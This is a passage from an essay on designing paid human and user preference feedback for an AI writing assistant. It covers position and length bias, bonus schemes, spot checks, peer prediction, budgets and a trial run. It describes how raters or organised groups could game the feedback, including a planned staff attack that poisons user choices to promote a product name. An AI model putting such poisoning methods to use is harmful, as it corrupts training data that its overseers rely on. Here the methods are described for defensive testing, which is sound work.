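The software shows two drafts for a random 5% of requests. It chooses these requests before either draft exists, so the model can't influence which of its drafts get compared. Both drafts appear at the same moment. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site for comparing AI-written programs that also shows both results at once.

The order of the drafts is random too, but that isn't enough. Copilot Arena also randomized the order, and Chi and colleagues found that users took the upper completion 86% of the time. Suppose some users always took the upper completion, and position had no effect on the others. Those users would then have cast 72% of the votes, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. A model that people really preferred 70% of the time would win only 56% of the votes, and the designer would need more than ten times as many votes to be equally sure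 of the result.

The problem is probably less serious than it looks. Users spent a median of 6 seconds before choosing the upper completion and 9 seconds before choosing the lower one, so many may have read the upper one and found it good enough. But users could also select the upper one with a simpler keystroke. The writing assistant therefore shows its drafts side by side, with identical buttons.

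A choice counts only if at least half of the draft's text is still in the email when the user sends it. The software also drops pairs that barely differ and choices made too quickly. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly filtered its 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, removing ties, pairs that differed in less than 5% of their characters, and votes from people who had spent less than 60 seconds or more than ten minutes on the sites. For two short emails, a minimum of 15 seconds is more sensible. Any minimum will discard votes from users who saw at a glance that one draft had the wrong name in it, so the designer should check whether those votes would change the result.

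No account can supply more than five of the 10,000 choices, and accounts less than two weeks old supply none.

### Checks and pay for the panel

The panel compares 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs, chosen at random from those whose users have agreed to let strangers read their drafts. Two raters judge each pair separately, which makes 4,000 judgements. Twenty raters do 200 each, so each supplies 5% of the panel's work.

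Each batch of 200 includes 20 pairs that editors have already judged. Two editors look at each candidate pair, and the designer keeps only pairs on which they agree. In every batch, the editors prefer the longer draft in ten of these pairs and the shorter draft in the other ten. Their choice also appears on the left in exactly half. Each verdict serves to check both raters, which halves the editors' work. (Zarkoob and colleagues found that this economy can backfire if the chance of a check depends on the rater's answer, but here it doesn't.)

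A rater gets a base fee of $80, which covers the time needed to read 200 pairs, and a bonus of $25 for each match with the editors after the tenth, so 15 matches earn a bonus of $125. The unchecked pairs carry no bonus, because paying raters to match each other would make the length shortcut more attractive.

To estimate how many votes come from a chatbot, the designer has each rater do 20 of the 200 comparisons on a video call.

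### The budget for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose 40% of the pairs shown to users produce a choice that counts. Collecting 10,000 choices then takes 25,000 pairs. Suppose also that the editors agree on 80% of pairs and prefer the shorter draft in 40% of those. They then have to judge 320 pairs to find 100 in which the shorter draft is better.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra drafts | 25,000 × $0.02 | $500 |
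| Base fees | 20 batches × $80 | $1,600 |
| Bonuses, if everyone reads carefully | 20 batches × $135 | $2,700 |
| Editors | 640 verdicts × 3 minutes = 32 hours at $60 | $1,920 |
| Supervisors on video calls | 12.8 hours at $12.50 | $160 |
| **Total** | | **$6,880** |

This comes to $0.69 per comparison, excluding engineers' salaries and the trial run. If the panel judged all 10,000 pairs once at the same rates, its pay alone would be $10,750. Editors account for 28% of the budget but see only 320 pairs.

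### What each strategy earns

If the editors' agreed verdicts are right 95% of the time, a careful rater matches 77% of them. The table shows each strategy's average pay per batch, minus $80 for time spent reading. It also shows the damage to the panel if 30% of raters use the strategy and the rest read carefully.

| Strategy | Expected reward | Damage | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
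| Careful reading | $135 | None: 80% of votes go to the better draft | – |
| Random | $102 | The better draft's share falls to 71% | About 50% agreement with editors |
| Always first (left) | $80 | The same fall to 71% | Share of left-hand choices |
| Longer draft | $80 | The better draft gets 56% of votes when it is the shorter one | Choices on pairs where editors prefer the shorter draft |
| Pasted chatbot verdict | $238 | Accuracy looks normal, but the votes aren't human opinions | Agreement with a chatbot drops on the video call |
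| Organised group | Whatever the result is worth to it | 50 accounts can add 250 choices, or 45% of a subject that has 300 honest ones | Accounts that choose alike on one subject and against the panel |

Someone who reads half the pairs and guesses the rest nets about $110, so partial effort doesn't pay either. Careful reading nets slightly more than guessing even if it is only 73% accurate. At 66.9%, the accuracy of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, guessing would net more, and the designer would need a larger bonus or an easier question.

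The bonus can't deter raters from copying a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, as assumed in the table. Comparing the panel's votes with users' choices may help expose this copying. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 AI judges to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen. The best judge for each kind of task was right 56% to 68% of the time, even after the researchers left out pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order. The majority vote of human annotators matched the developer's choice on 67% to 83% of pairs, though the researchers tested only 30 pairs for each kind of task. A newer chatbot may predict people better, so the video calls are still necessary alongside this comparison.

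An organised group has to do more work than the table suggests. Only 5% of requests show two drafts, so the group must make at least 5,000 requests to get 250 choices. The designer can also hold back feedback on any subject where most of it comes from a few connected accounts.

### Why noisy scores force larger payments

The bonus starts at the eleventh match to save money. If the designer paid for every match, about $15 each would be enough to make reading worthwhile, but a careful rater would collect $228 per batch. When only matches above ten count, the minimum is about $18 each, and a careful rater collects $96. (The design pays $25 to leave a margin.)

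*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives a starker example. Full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The last dollar's worth of effort adds only 0.1 points, so each point has to pay $10 to make full effort worthwhile, and the worker receives an average of $100 for $10 of work. Subtracting nine points from every score would reduce average pay to $10, but individual scores vary and can be as low as zero, so some workers would owe money.

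Noise adds to the cost because careless raters sometimes earn bonuses by luck. With 20 checks per batch, the writing assistant's careful raters must average at least $96 in bonuses. With four checks and a bonus for matches above two, they must average $120. With two checks and a bonus for matches above one, they must average $138.

*Spot Check Equivalence* includes a simple model of this effect. Two workers compete for a prize, effort e costs each of them e², and each score equals effort plus random error with variance 1 + σ², where σ² is the noise that the scoring rule adds. Both workers will make effort e if the prize is

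4e × √(π(1 + σ²)),

provided that the prize also covers their effort. Extra effort improves a worker's chance of winning less when luck matters more, so the prize has to grow. If the scoring rule doubles the standard deviation of the scores, the prize doubles too.

Zhang and Schoenebeck recommend paying workers by rank, for example with one large prize or equal prizes for the top group. In their simulations with 52 workers, this cost much less than paying in proportion to the score at nearly every level of effort. But pay by rank, like other pay that isn't proportional to the score, can reward a dishonest strategy that makes a worker's score more variable. Adding random noise to everyone's score can remove this incentive but requires larger prizes. The writing assistant's bonus has a mild form of the same problem. Random clicking is as inaccurate as always choosing the left-hand draft, but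 it earns $22 more because raters get a bonus for a lucky batch and no penalty for an unlucky one.

### Comparing scoring rules before launch

Cutting the checks from 20 per batch to four would save about $1,500 of editors' time and add only about $500 to the minimum bonuses. But 23% of careful raters would get no bonus, compared with fewer than 1% with 20 checks.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that designers have neglected this kind of fairness. A rule has high measurement integrity if raters' rewards reliably reflect the quality of their reports. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as getting a B for certain.

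The researchers simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' work from 0 to 10, then repeated the test with real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course. When graders were honest, some of the best results came from a simple rule that penalised distance from the average of all the grades a piece of work received. Most peer-prediction rules measured quality less well, and many did worse than output agreement. Kong's determinant rule has a strong theoretical guarantee, but it would have given every student zero unless they changed the set-up.

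The plain rule was also easy to game. In simulated classes of 100, a student could rise in the ranking by moving each grade towards the expected average. Burrell and Schoenebeck got a better balance by combining peer prediction with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. One such rule almost never rewarded the dishonest strategies they tested, but they did not test a shortcut that graders might share, such as grading by length. For the writing assistant, this suggests using agreement between panel members to spot raters who need help, but not to set their pay.

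*Spot Check Equivalence* turns such comparisons into a single figure, an equivalent rate of spot checks. Zero means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 100% means it is as good as checking every item against the truth. To calculate the rate, the designer scores many real or simulated raters on items with known answers, measures how closely their scores correlate with their accuracy, and finds the spot-check rate that gives the same correlation.

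A designer without known answers can estimate the scoring rule's sensitivity by replacing some of one rater's reports with noise, measuring how far that rater's score falls, and dividing the fall by the standard deviation of all the scores. *Spot Check Equivalence* proves that sensitivity and measurement integrity rise together when all raters make the same effort and their scores are roughly normally distributed.

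In the running example, reading an item instead of guessing raises a rater's chance of agreeing with a careful partner from 50% to 68%. Dividing that gain of 0.18 by the standard deviation of one agreement score, 0.466, gives 0.386. If the designer instead checks a fixed share q of each rater's items, the corresponding figure is 0.75 × √q. The two figures are equal when q is about 26%, so scoring agreement is as useful as checking about a quarter of the items.

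That figure depends on the kind of spot check used for comparison. If each rater's number of checks is left to chance, the extra noise weakens spot checking, and the equivalent rate rises to about 64%. The simulations in *Spot Check Equivalence* also left this number to chance. With 50 raters, 500 items and four possible answers, output agreement did better than checking 60% of items at a moderate level of effort.

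Gao and colleagues were much more pessimistic about peer prediction, partly because they assumed that lazy raters all see the same signal, whereas lazy raters in these simulations answered at random. They also fixed the reward for each item, while *Spot Check Equivalence* lets the designer adjust payments and pay by rank. *Spot Check Equivalence* accepts that the criticism could be very strong where raters have an easy shortcut, such as judging chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound. In the running example, if the partner picks the longer answer, a rater who reads the answers is less likely to agree with the partner, so the equivalent rate falls from 26% to zero. A designer should therefore test each rule on simulated raters who pick the longer answer or copy a chatbot, as well as on careful raters and guessers.

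### The trial run

Simulations can't show what people will do, so the designer recruits 75 testers who won't join the panel later. Each tester compares 50 pairs that editors have judged, and does the last ten on a video call. Twenty of the pairs count towards the bonus, and all payments are a quarter of the planned amounts.

Thirty testers work under the bonus scheme. Another 30 receive a flat $54, the average a careful rater in the bonus group would earn, so any difference between the groups comes from how they are paid. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) models a similar comparison between flat pay and a bonus contest for two reviewers, and finds that the contest motivates reviewers who meet the effort condition.

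The designer pays the other 15 testers to cheat. They keep any bonus they earn and may use chatbots, scripts and a group chat. The highest earner not flagged by the monitoring wins $50, which gives testers a reason to hide their methods, as real cheats would. The whole panel trial costs about $4,200.

With 30 people in each group, the difference in accuracy between the bonus and flat-pay groups is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, if true accuracy varies across raters with a standard deviation of 8 points. A small improvement could therefore go unnoticed.

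The assistant shows two drafts for 1% of requests over two weeks. Staff members with 20 accounts try to make one product name more common in the drafts that users appear to prefer. The designer keeps all choices from this period out of training.

### Results that would stop the launch

The designer sets the limits before seeing any data, because a team that wants to launch can explain away almost any bad number afterwards.

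| Measurement | Expected result | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus group's agreement with editors | 77% | It is below 72%, or below the flat-pay group's |
| Pay of cheats who don't use AI | Less than careful raters net after their time | They average more |
| Cheats' agreement with the chatbot they use | 25 points lower on the video call | It drops by less than 10 points |
| Choice of the left-hand draft | 50% | It exceeds 55% on the panel or 70% among users |
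| Choice of the longer draft when editors prefer the shorter | 23% | It exceeds 33% |
| Matching votes that took both raters under 20 seconds | Very few | They exceed 10% of matches |
| Panel's agreement with users' choices | 67–83%, as in the coding tests | It is below 60% |
| Staff attack on user feedback | The limits block it | The monitoring misses it |

Some of these limits help estimate how much of the rating is careless. If users choose the left-hand draft 70% of the time, up to 40% of choices may be automatic. If the panel picks the longer draft 33% of the time when editors prefer the shorter, about one rater in eight may be judging by length alone. Fast matches need a separate limit because two raters who use the same shortcut can agree quickly without favouring either side.

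If the bonus and flat-pay groups do equally well, the designer can drop the bonus and keep the checks. If the trial fails in any other way, the designer has to change the design and repeat the trial with new testers, since the original testers know what is being monitored. The same measurements continue after launch because gaming may take longer to develop than the trial allows. Each tester works for less than two hours, and players in the candy experiment needed several rounds to settle on a common answer.
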